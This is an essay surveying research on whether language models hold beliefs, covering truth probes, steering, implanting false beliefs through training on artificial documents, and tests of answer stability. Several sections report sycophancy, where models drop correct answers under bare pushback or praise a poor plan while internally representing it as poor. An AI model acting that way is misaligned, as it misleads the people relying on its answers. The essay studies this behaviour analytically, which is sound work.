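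Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a test of this kind. They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false, pushed the activations towards falsity, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding version, in which the model advises someone going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, the direction affects its practical reasoning as well as its true-or-false answers. The change in the output has to be appropriate, because a large enough push in almost any direction could make the output worse.

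### Four criteria, and what else can meet them

Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient on its own, because something other than a belief can meet it.

**Accuracy** means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs explain that better than false ones. A probe's designers need easy questions, about sentences whose truth nobody disputes, just as someone trying to understand an unknown language starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining.

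Many other properties coincide with truth on such sentences. A state that marked whether scientists accept a claim would score almost perfectly. But a system could represent what scientists accept without accepting it itself, just as an atheist can know which sentences agree with Catholic doctrine.

One of the first truth probes had a simpler version of this problem. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false and reported high accuracy. The sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of true and false sentences. The probes failed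 even after some training on other negated sentences.

Later research by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. They found two directions in models' activations that separate true sentences from false ones. One works the same way for all sentences, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Suppose each contributes +1 for a true affirmative sentence and −1 for a false one. Because the two always agree on affirmative sentences, a probe trained only on those may add them, giving +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones. For a true negated sentence, the general direction still contributes +1 but the other contributes −1. For a false negated sentence, the contributions are −1 and +1. Both totals are 0, so the probe can't distinguish the two sentences.

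**Coherence** means that a probe's readings are consistent with each other. If the probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same reading. It should also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Coherence here is a test of whether there is a belief at all, which is a separate question from whether believers ought to be coherent.

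Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent reader who gives "even" a probability of 0.3 gives "odd" 0.7. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without any labels. They paired each statement with its negation and chose the probe with the lowest average value of this loss:

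[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

Here p(x⁺) is the probe's reading for the statement and p(x⁻) is its reading for the negation. The first term is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe that always reads 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term penalises readings near 0.5. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, readings of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and readings of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

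Readings of 0.1 for a statement and 0.9 for its negation also give a loss of 0.01. The loss is therefore the same for a probe that detects truth and one that detects falsehood, and it can be just as low for a probe that detects any other property that a statement has and its negation lacks. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that too many structures other than belief are coherent. In a carefully plotted detective novel, for example, if the butler was in the pantry at nine, he was not in the garden. A model could represent everything that is true in the story, without contradiction, and believe none of it.

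**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading a model's internal representations works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants. It matters because researchers can train a probe only on questions they can answer, but they want to use it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject. It would then still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where to look for its beliefs about a new subject.

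A state that marks whether a sentence is in English or French would easily meet this criterion, since it works whether the sentence is about cities or plants. Truth may be represented less uniformly. Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities had different truth directions. They also found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later layers. That would make sense if a model evaluates "A" and "B" before it evaluates "A and B". If so, a better theory of which layers to probe might reveal more uniformity.

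**Use** means that the model tends to rely on the state when it generates text, in the way one relies on a belief. Steering is the main test, but a model can also rely on a representation of somebody else's belief. Suppose the prompt describes a red cup that Anna thinks is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it really is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) traced this ability to two separable mechanisms, a "slot" that holds a value such as a colour and a "router" that selects the value the question asks for.

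The slot does not seem to indicate whether the colour it holds comes from Anna's belief or from the real cup. The researchers located the part of the activations that held the colour in Anna's belief and swapped it into the computation about the real cup. According to the study's web page, this moved the model's readout 87% to 95% of the way to the substituted value in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The state representing "blue" therefore affects the model's reasoning, even though the model doesn't take the cup to be blue. Researchers who found only the slot and showed that changing it changed an answer could easily conclude that the model shares Anna's mistaken belief.

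Requiring all four criteria excludes most of these states that only resemble beliefs. The detective novel example fails on accuracy, and so does the state that distinguishes English from French. The state that marks what scientists accept is harder to exclude. If a model relied on it for every question about the world, on every subject, it is not obvious what it would lack. It might then qualify under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which is whether a representation can usefully play the role of belief.

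### Larger models and implanted beliefs

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its output, and on single attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. This fits the early failures, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences about cities can track any feature that happens to correlate with truth in those sentences, and varied data makes that harder.

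Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence in all the models. They measured it by using calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by applying probes trained on one dataset to another. A moderate score is difficult to interpret because it could come from incoherent beliefs or from a poor probe of coherent ones. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a modest version of the idea that a belief is whatever state has the right causal role. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness could accept every measurement and still disagree with this conclusion.

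Researchers can also give a model a false belief on purpose and test how deeply the model holds it. One test is whether the claim affects answers several logical steps away. Suppose researchers train a model to say that a 300-metre tower is 600 metres tall, then ask how long a lift moving at 2 metres a second takes to reach the top. A model that had absorbed the claim would say five minutes, while one that had only memorised the sentence might still say two and a half. A second test is whether the claim survives when a user challenges it or tells the model to examine its own answer. In a third, researchers use linear probes to see whether the model represents the claim in the same way as facts it learned in ordinary training.

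Neither putting the claim in the prompt nor editing a stored fact directly inside the network implanted the claim deeply. Further training on artificial documents written as if the claim were true often did. The implanted claims then behaved much like ordinary knowledge, except for those that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those were easily overturned, and probes showed that the model represented them differently from what it had really learned. Such a claim presumably conflicts with so much else in the model that training on a few documents cannot make everything consistent with it.

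These experiments support the representationalist view because the evidence from models' internals agrees with the evidence from their behavior. A model can repeat an implanted claim every time someone asks and still hold it only superficially. In the clearest cases, the probes identified the same claims that the model abandoned under further questioning.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

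Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from states that resemble it. Their main example is acceptance, the attitude of a lawyer who treats her client's innocence as a premise whether or not she believes in it. Acceptance can meet the criteria of use, uniformity and coherence, because what someone accepts affects what she does, can concern any subject, and has to be reasonably consistent with the other things she accepts. If most of what she accepts is also true, accuracy won't distinguish acceptance from belief either.

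Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Belief responds to evidence and otherwise stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. In Bratman's example, a man believes in every context that a ladder is stable, but whether he relies on it without testing it depends on how far he could fall. To find out which attitude a model has, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does. A list of true and false sentences contains no such variation. Friedman and Duede think that designing a suitable dataset for a probe would be a research project in itself.

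Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers will find the concepts they went looking for. In work on Othello-GPT, probes that classified squares as black or white gave very different results from probes that classified them relative to the player whose turn it was. A researcher who labels sentences "true" and "false" could likewise miss a state that tracks what is reasonable or what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that birds fly, and biologists had to see birds flying before they could ask what feathers contribute. They argue that researchers should likewise observe what models do in many kinds of conversation before looking for the mechanisms. They doubt that studying a model's internal workings will provide even the largest part of the answer, though they don't reject such study.

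Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about studying a model's internals. They point out that researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but complete access to what happens in the network. Friedman and Duede answer that even perfect access might be neither necessary nor sufficient, because the role of an inner state can depend on circumstances that an isolated test leaves out.

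A representationalist can agree that researchers need behaviour to recognise a belief and still deny that belief consists in behaviour. Doctors identified diabetes by thirst and sugary urine long before they knew about insulin, but these are only symptoms of the disease. The same behaviour can also have different explanations. The chatbot that praises a poor business plan might believe the plan is good, or it might be flattering the user. If a reliable probe showed that it represented the plan as poor while writing the praise, flattery would be the better explanation.

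The two approaches can also be combined. Suppose a model reads the same description of a mushroom in two conversations. In one, the user is writing a quiz, and the model answers that the mushroom is edible. In the other, the user is about to cook the mushroom, and the model advises against it. If the probe's reading for "This mushroom is edible" is the same in both, the higher stakes have made the model more cautious without changing its estimate. If the reading is lower in the cooking conversation, although the evidence is the same, the state behaves more like acceptance than belief, however well the probe separated true sentences from false ones in training.

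## Whether a model's view stays the same across repetition, pressure and new evidence

A belief doesn't have to last long. A woman who believes her bus is coming stops believing this when she reads a notice at the stop saying it isn't, but she did believe it until then. If she had stopped because a child beside her kept chanting "no bus", we might wonder whether she had ever believed it. Schwitzgebel's belief* has to stay fairly stable unless there is evidence against it, and Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance partly by what changes each. So a model whose answers about hot water vary may still believe something about it, depending on what makes them vary.

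Suppose a chatbot answers that hot water can freeze faster than cold, and later answers that it can't. The change may be sampling noise, where the sampling program happened to pick the less likely word the second time and any view behind the answer stayed the same. It may be a revision, which is a change of view in response to evidence or argument, such as a careful experiment the user pasted in that found no such effect. Or it may be drift, which is a change of view that no evidence or argument explains. For example, the user may have only typed "No, it can't" four times, and the model now gives "Yes" a much lower probability than before.

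If a model answers a yes-or-no question differently before and after a conversation, those two answers are too few to show whether the change was noise, drift or revision. If researchers ask the question a hundred times before the conversation and a hundred times after it, noise will leave the proportion of yeses about the same, whereas drift or revision will shift it. Separating drift from revision is harder, because researchers have to decide whether anything said in the conversation was a reason to change the answer.

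### What a reason should do to a credence

For credences, the standard answer is Bayes' rule. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence, the credence in H after learning E should be:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the credence beforehand, and P(E | H) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a patient has an infection. A blood test comes back positive with probability 0.8 if he has it and 0.3 if he doesn't. Out of 100 such patients, 60 would be infected and 40 uninfected, and 48 of the infected patients and 12 of the uninfected ones would test positive. A positive result should therefore raise the model's credence to 48/60, or 0.8. Of the 40 patients who test negative, 12 would be infected, so a negative result should lower it to 12/40, or 0.3.

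Before the test, the model has a 60% chance of ending up with a credence of 0.8 and a 40% chance of ending up with 0.3, so its expected later credence is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as its present credence. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it holds however good or bad the test is. If the model's expected later credence were 0.7, its present credence should already be 0.7, without waiting for the result.

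Suppose a user who has not seen the test types "You are wrong." If he knows nothing about the patient and would say this half the time whether or not the model is right, the rule gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), which is still 0.6. His objection is evidence against the model's claim only if he is more likely to make it when the model is wrong. If he objects to 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, the credence should fall to 1/3, and a model that yielded to such a well-informed user would be revising its view. Even then, a second "You are wrong" from him should add little to the first, because someone who has just objected will probably object again whether or not the model is wrong.

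### The same question, again and again

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measures noise by giving a model the same prompt ten times for each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals. The study tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, up from 80.2% for GPT-3.5, and its answers varied on only about 95 of the 719. Washington State University and SciTechDaily give a consistency figure of 73%, which is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times. That figure leaves out the 13.9% it judged wrongly all ten times, although those answers were just as consistent.

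GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed between 78% and 81% across the ten rounds, with no steady rise or fall, as one would expect if the variation were mostly noise. When it answered "true" nine times and "false" once, the single "false" is weak evidence against a belief. Cicek also mentions cases where it gave each answer five times. It had no settled view in those cases, though it could still have had a credence near 0.5. ChatGPT called most of the false hypotheses true, so some of its consistent errors may come from a habit of saying "true" rather than from a belief about marketing.

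A more informative test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measured how far the spread of answers shifted. They tested 16 models on six sets of questions, and ten more models on one set. Steadier answers were more often right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right one had the higher steadiness score 92% of the time for arithmetic and 82% for short factual questions, but only 60% for high-school statistics. Guessing would give 50%. On the statistics questions, newer models were steadier than older ones.

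In these tests, each question began a new conversation. When a model answers repeatedly in one conversation, it can read its earlier answers, which may influence later ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. It received no new information about the question, so by the martingale property its probabilities should have stayed the same on average. Instead they shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the model was first shown five answers sampled in the ordinary way. Further training that penalised such shifts also reduced the drift, without making the answers less accurate.

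A model can pass this test and still lack a settled view. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with seven balls marked "yes" and three marked "no", each time putting the ball back with another of the same kind. If the first ball is a "yes", the chance of drawing "yes" next rises from 70% to about 73%. If it is a "no", the chance falls to about 64%. Weighted by how likely each draw is, the two new chances average 70%, so the urn has the martingale property. Yet through luck alone, it may end up with mostly "yes" balls in one run and mostly "no" balls in another. A model's own random answers could shift its view in the same way. Researchers therefore need to check how far the view drifts within individual conversations, as well as whether the average across conversations changes.

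### Pressure without evidence

Most research on drift concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a sycophantic model abandons a correct answer because the user pushed back, without any new evidence. The paper cites earlier work that traced the tendency to post-training, in which the people who rated answers, and the programs trained on their ratings, favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

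UNESCO and University College London presented a large test of this kind, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. In one experiment, the researchers asked 15 models neutral questions about climate science and then disputed their correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, the models were right about 90% of the time at first, but repeated challenges reduced this by 31 to 35 percentage points. If few wrong answers became right, they abandoned between a third and two-fifths of their correct answers. All 15 accepted at least one false claim, and some agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

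When AI models in a UNESCO study on climate science switched to a wrong answer, eight out of ten switches came at the user's first mild disagreement. UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation*, which relays the Guardian's account, also describes the figure as a share of the switches. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* instead presents it as the rate at which models gave way to mild disagreement, and TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight out of ten models gave way. The Hindustan Times reading doesn't fit the other figures, because accuracy would have fallen to about 18%. If the figure is a share of the switches, only about one in ten answers that survived the first objection changed later. The models apparently held some answers quite firmly and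 others hardly at all.

Some models can even be talked into accepting falsehoods they have just made up. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each model produced true and false statements, checked them, and then answered again after a nudge from a user. Claude resisted the nudges best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. No model could always tell which of its own statements were true.

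Repetition had similar effects on an older group of models. Kelley's *Study*, a University of Arizona news article, describes an experiment in *Scientific Reports* that repeated false statements in long conversations with seven models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5). Developers had released all of them by early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more easily swayed on obscure topics, as a believer who was less sure of those topics would be.

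Some of these models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation. Reasons can hardly explain these changes, because repeating a statement adds no argument for or against it. But four of the seven models corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance, which suggests that they had kept the correct information throughout.

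### When a changed answer is not a changed view

Counting changed answers can overstate how much a model's view shifts. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable of the seven models, mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which covers five languages, reports that models often use affirmative phrasing when they disagree. A reply such as "You're right to ask about sunspots" may be the start of a correction, but a hasty reader could count it as the model giving in.

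Random variation in a model's answers can also look like an effect of pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that an earlier study of ten models had no comparison in which nobody objected. If a model says "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time in fresh conversations, 30% of its "Yes" answers will turn into "No" when someone asks again in a new conversation. A study that found 30% of them changing after an objection would therefore not show that the objection had any effect.

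One remedy is to test only answers that the model gives reliably. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model still answers correctly when the options swap places. This makes it more likely that the model knows the answer, but it leaves fewer cases to study. For one small model, Gemma-2-9B, only 12 examples remained in the test with content-free objections.

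The objection may also contain something that looks like evidence. SycEval, the benchmark that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* examines, has four levels of objection, from a bare denial to a made-up citation. A model that can't check the citation may reasonably lower its credence, as a person might. Its view gets worse, but the change is still revision because the model is responding to evidence, even though that evidence is misleading. SycEval also counts changes towards the correct answer separately from changes away from it.

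An objection that offers no reasons or evidence can still lead a model to a better answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts how often models correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones, and finds that the balance depends on how much they can write before answering. A model with room to reason can respond to "Are you sure?" by checking its work. Bayes' rule describes a thinker who has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows, so it doesn't forbid changing an answer after finding a mistake in the reasoning. A student who finds a slip in her long division after her teacher raises an eyebrow has a good reason to change her answer, even though she has learned nothing new about numbers. If a model reverses itself at once without checking anything, the change looks more like drift.

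*Room to Reconsider* also cites studies in which the correct answer often remained in a model's intermediate representations when the model gave in to its user. A representationalist would say that such a model may only be flattering its user, like the chatbot that praised a poor business plan. On this view, the changed answer is evidence against belief only if the internal state changed too.

### Attempts to dislodge the obvious

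People also have beliefs that they would almost never give up. A core belief is one that many others depend on, so giving it up would force changes in those too. Someone who stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4 would have trouble with counting, measuring and paying for things. Being certain of a belief doesn't make it core. A man may be equally certain that he had toast for breakfast, but very little would change if he were wrong.

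In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to persuade models of five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They concede that the last concerns a more peripheral belief. They used 20 challenges, none of which contained evidence about the claim. In some, the user appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over anonymous texts. In others, the user argued that the model could not know anything, since it would have said the opposite if it had been trained on different data. In still others, the user turned the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its debating habits.

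The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with five conversations for each model and claim. Every model gave way in at least one conversation. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the newer models rejected the manipulative premises and held out even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way later, after conceding that their confidence only reflected their training data.

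When the models gave way, none of them kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. This is often the sensible response. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9999 that 2 + 2 = 4 and hears a valid argument against it from three premises, each of which she would give 0.9. Her credence that all three are true should then be at least 0.7, and so should her credence in the conclusion, which is currently 0.0001. She has to change something, and she has much more reason to doubt a premise than the sum, even if she can't tell which premise is wrong.

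Sokol and her co-authors counted a model as failing if it gave up a belief, or merely suspended judgement, in any of the five conversations, so their results don't show how often models give up beliefs. They didn't test less central beliefs in the same way, so the results also don't show that the models give up arithmetic as easily as those.

In some cases where a model gave in, it also seems to have been playing along. A user asked one DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data "like a shield", and it agreed to put the shield down before declaring that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o went on to describe the horizon and the sun of a flat world, beginning with the word "if". Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. A useful follow-up question would be how long a direct flight from Sydney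 to Santiago takes. A model that still answers about twelve or thirteen hours has not adopted the usual flat-Earth map, on which the two cities are much further apart.

These experiments are therefore evidence that the models do not firmly believe the five truths, but weaker evidence that they do not believe them at all. A person who is argued out of a view after fifteen rounds of clever philosophy did believe it beforehand. The improvement in four months also suggests that much of the weakness came from how developers had trained the models, though the improvement may not extend to arguments that developers have not yet trained them to resist.

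### A secret that nobody wrote down

Views can also change when nobody objects to them. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of Twenty Questions. One model had to secretly choose from ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and a second model asked yes-or-no questions to find out which it had chosen. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model for its choice in the copy, so that their question did not appear in the game itself.

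In the number game, the supposed secret changed on 17% of turns for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-v3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other game, it changed on 11% to 38% of turns, and nearly every game of either kind contained at least one change. The researchers set the temperature to zero for these tests, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Letting the models reason before answering did not reliably reduce the changes. In the number game, Claude's rate fell to 71%, but DeepSeek's rose to 54%.

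GPT-4o's answers still never contradicted one another. Someone could play hangman this way without thinking of a word, by giving replies that fit the letters already on the page. The models probably never chose anything and instead worked out a suitable answer each time someone asked. When the target was written in the context, it stayed the same. The models could in principle have kept a choice in their activations, because the computation for later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones, but they evidently did not do so reliably.

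The game gives good reason to doubt a model that says "I have thought of a number", and to doubt any other view it supposedly formed silently during a conversation. It is much less relevant to whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France. Training has already fixed the weights that produce that answer, so the model doesn't have to hold on to an arbitrary choice.

Luo and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its reported target steady. The rate of change fell from 37% to 14%, but its answers in the game still contradicted one another.

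### Learning from evidence

A believer should change its views when evidence arrives, in the right direction and by a suitable amount. A model that never changed its answers would fail to do this, even though it would pass every test of resistance. Bayes' rule is easier to test in its ratio form. Divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after the evidence should equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the infection example, the odds start at 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A positive result is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if the patient is infected as if not. The new odds are therefore 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

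In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduce a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In one example, a text about literature continues "My favourite author is", and they compare the probabilities a model gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They then insert "I prefer reading social observers" and see how the odds change. To calculate how much the odds should have changed under Bayes' theorem, they reverse the order and measure the probability the model gives to the inserted sentence after each author's name. The coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes, both on a logarithmic scale, over 6,460 comparisons.

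They tested base models from five families, and the largest model had about 14 billion weights. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with size, and the odds moved in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases. But the odds moved too little in all the models, and even in the best the average change was a little under half of what the rule required. If a model like that started with a probability of 0.6 for the infection, a positive test would raise it to about 0.71 instead of 0.8.

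The result is hard to apply to belief, because Imran and colleagues measured the probabilities of words. As Keeling and Street argue, these need not be credences, and the probability a model gives to "Jane Austen" is at best an estimate of what an imaginary speaker will say next. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to their evidence sentences being far less probable than names like "Jane Austen". The models were also small and had no post-training. Still, the trend with size gives some support to the idea that more capable models treat evidence more as Bayes' rule requires.

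In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B with an ideal Bayesian assistant on a task that requires learning over several rounds. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three new flights and then sees which one the user prefers. To do well, it has to work out how much the user cares about price, stops, duration and departure time. The original model matched the ideal assistant's choice about a third of the time, as often as guessing would. A version trained on the users' true choices matched it 69% of the time, and a version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, matched it 84% of the time. Training on the recommendations probably worked better because the ideal assistant's early guesses reflect what someone can fairly conclude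 from one or two choices, whereas the users' true choices contain information that nobody could have had yet.

Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to the trained models, as it should, since the same evidence should support the same conclusion in any order. The researchers could also use linear probes to recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of the best version, and when they altered these estimates, its recommendations changed somewhat. Tsvilodub and colleagues thus have evidence that the model uses something like a credence that responds to evidence. But the model was specially trained for this one narrow task, so the results show that such networks can learn to do this, not that chatbots usually do.

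### Whether people do any better

One reply is that people waver too, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, and one hesitant participant became nearly certain that chemtrails are real. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports a study in which a misleading chatbot gave people false memories and made them less confident in their true ones.

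But these people were given arguments and false information, so they were mostly revising their views on bad evidence. A closer parallel is Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. Some of them told him afterwards that they had gone along without believing the answer. A model that agrees with its user while still representing the correct answer internally would be doing something similar. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through their 20 challenges, so their experiment can't show that people are firmer than models.

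The comparison shows that a belief can survive some noise, some flattery and an occasional defeat in argument, but not every kind of instability. Suppose a man says that Lyon is the capital of France whenever someone frowns at "Paris", switches back when someone frowns at "Lyon", and changes his plans for visiting the capital each time. He has no view about which city is the capital, whereas an unsure person would still lean one way and want to look it up. If a model gives up right and wrong answers to a question equally readily, and its inferences and advice change too, there is as little reason to credit it with a belief on that question. If it gives up the wrong answer much more easily, or keeps acting on the right one after agreeing with the user, it probably has a belief that it doesn't defend well.

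Models also differ from people in how long a change of view lasts. Someone who is argued out of a belief usually still lacks it the next day. Persuading a model that the Earth is flat doesn't change its weights, so unless the system saves notes between conversations, it will say the Earth is round in the next one. Whether the model has then regained its belief or a different believer has answered depends on what counts as the believer.

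## Which entity would hold the belief

If a chatbot says on Monday that hot water can freeze faster than cold and on Tuesday that it can't, the same weights produced both answers, but in separate conversations and perhaps on machines in different cities. Anyone who thinks the answers express beliefs has to say which entity holds each belief. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, it arises even for people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, because they still have to decide how many believers the fiction contains.

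### The model, the hardware and the conversation

The simplest answer is that the model has the belief, meaning the network defined by its architecture and trained weights. What a chatbot learned in training is stored in those weights, and every conversation uses them, so different users get the same answer when they ask for the capital of France. But the same weights can produce a tutor in one conversation and a flat-Earther in another, and no single set of beliefs fits both. Beckmann and Butlin report two further objections from Chalmers. One is that a model in this sense is an abstract function, which could exist without ever running. The other is that the model stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas a believer who hears that the user lives in Lhasa should gain a new belief.

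A physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model for some period, is at least a concrete thing that changes as it works. But a chip can process many people's conversations in parallel, and a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, then to one in California. If the hardware held the beliefs, that conversation would have involved three believers, each also processing other people's conversations.

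Most philosophers who have written on the problem prefer the instance (in full, the virtual instance), which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware carries it. A phone call similarly remains one call while the phone switches between masts. The best argument for this view is that new information has its effects within a conversation. If a user mentions on Monday that she lives in Lhasa, the chatbot can warn her ten messages later that water boils at a lower temperature there, but a different user on Tuesday gets no such warning.

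Some chatbots send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. An instance involves only one model, so if the believer were an instance, each switch would replace it without the user noticing. Chalmers therefore argues that people talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads". A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. It lasts as long as the conversation, which is one of his criteria for what we talk to. The drawback is that the believer is then spread over different networks as well as different machines.

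### Whether anything lasts from one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument at length in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. The steps in a conversation are separate events, which might take place in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and only the text passes from one to the next. Birch allows that a single run of the network might have a momentary mental state, but he thinks the companion who seems to be there throughout is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Nobody would accept that the doctors were the same person, even if each left a full transcript for the next.

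Keeling and Street reply that the next doctor has a different brain. If she had the same memories and dispositions as the previous doctor, as two runs of the same model do, she would be psychologically continuous with him. They concede that this reply doesn't help when a chatbot switches between models of different sizes.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what happens inside the network. As the network processes each token, its attention heads compute and store two lists of numbers: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. At a later token, each head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links between tokens attention streams. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 8 heads in each of 80 layers, so at the 101st token the model draws on 64,000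 streams (8 × 80 × 100) of 128 numbers each.

Some of this information concerns what the model is about to write. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state representing "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The words "His hunger" alone do not reveal this plan.

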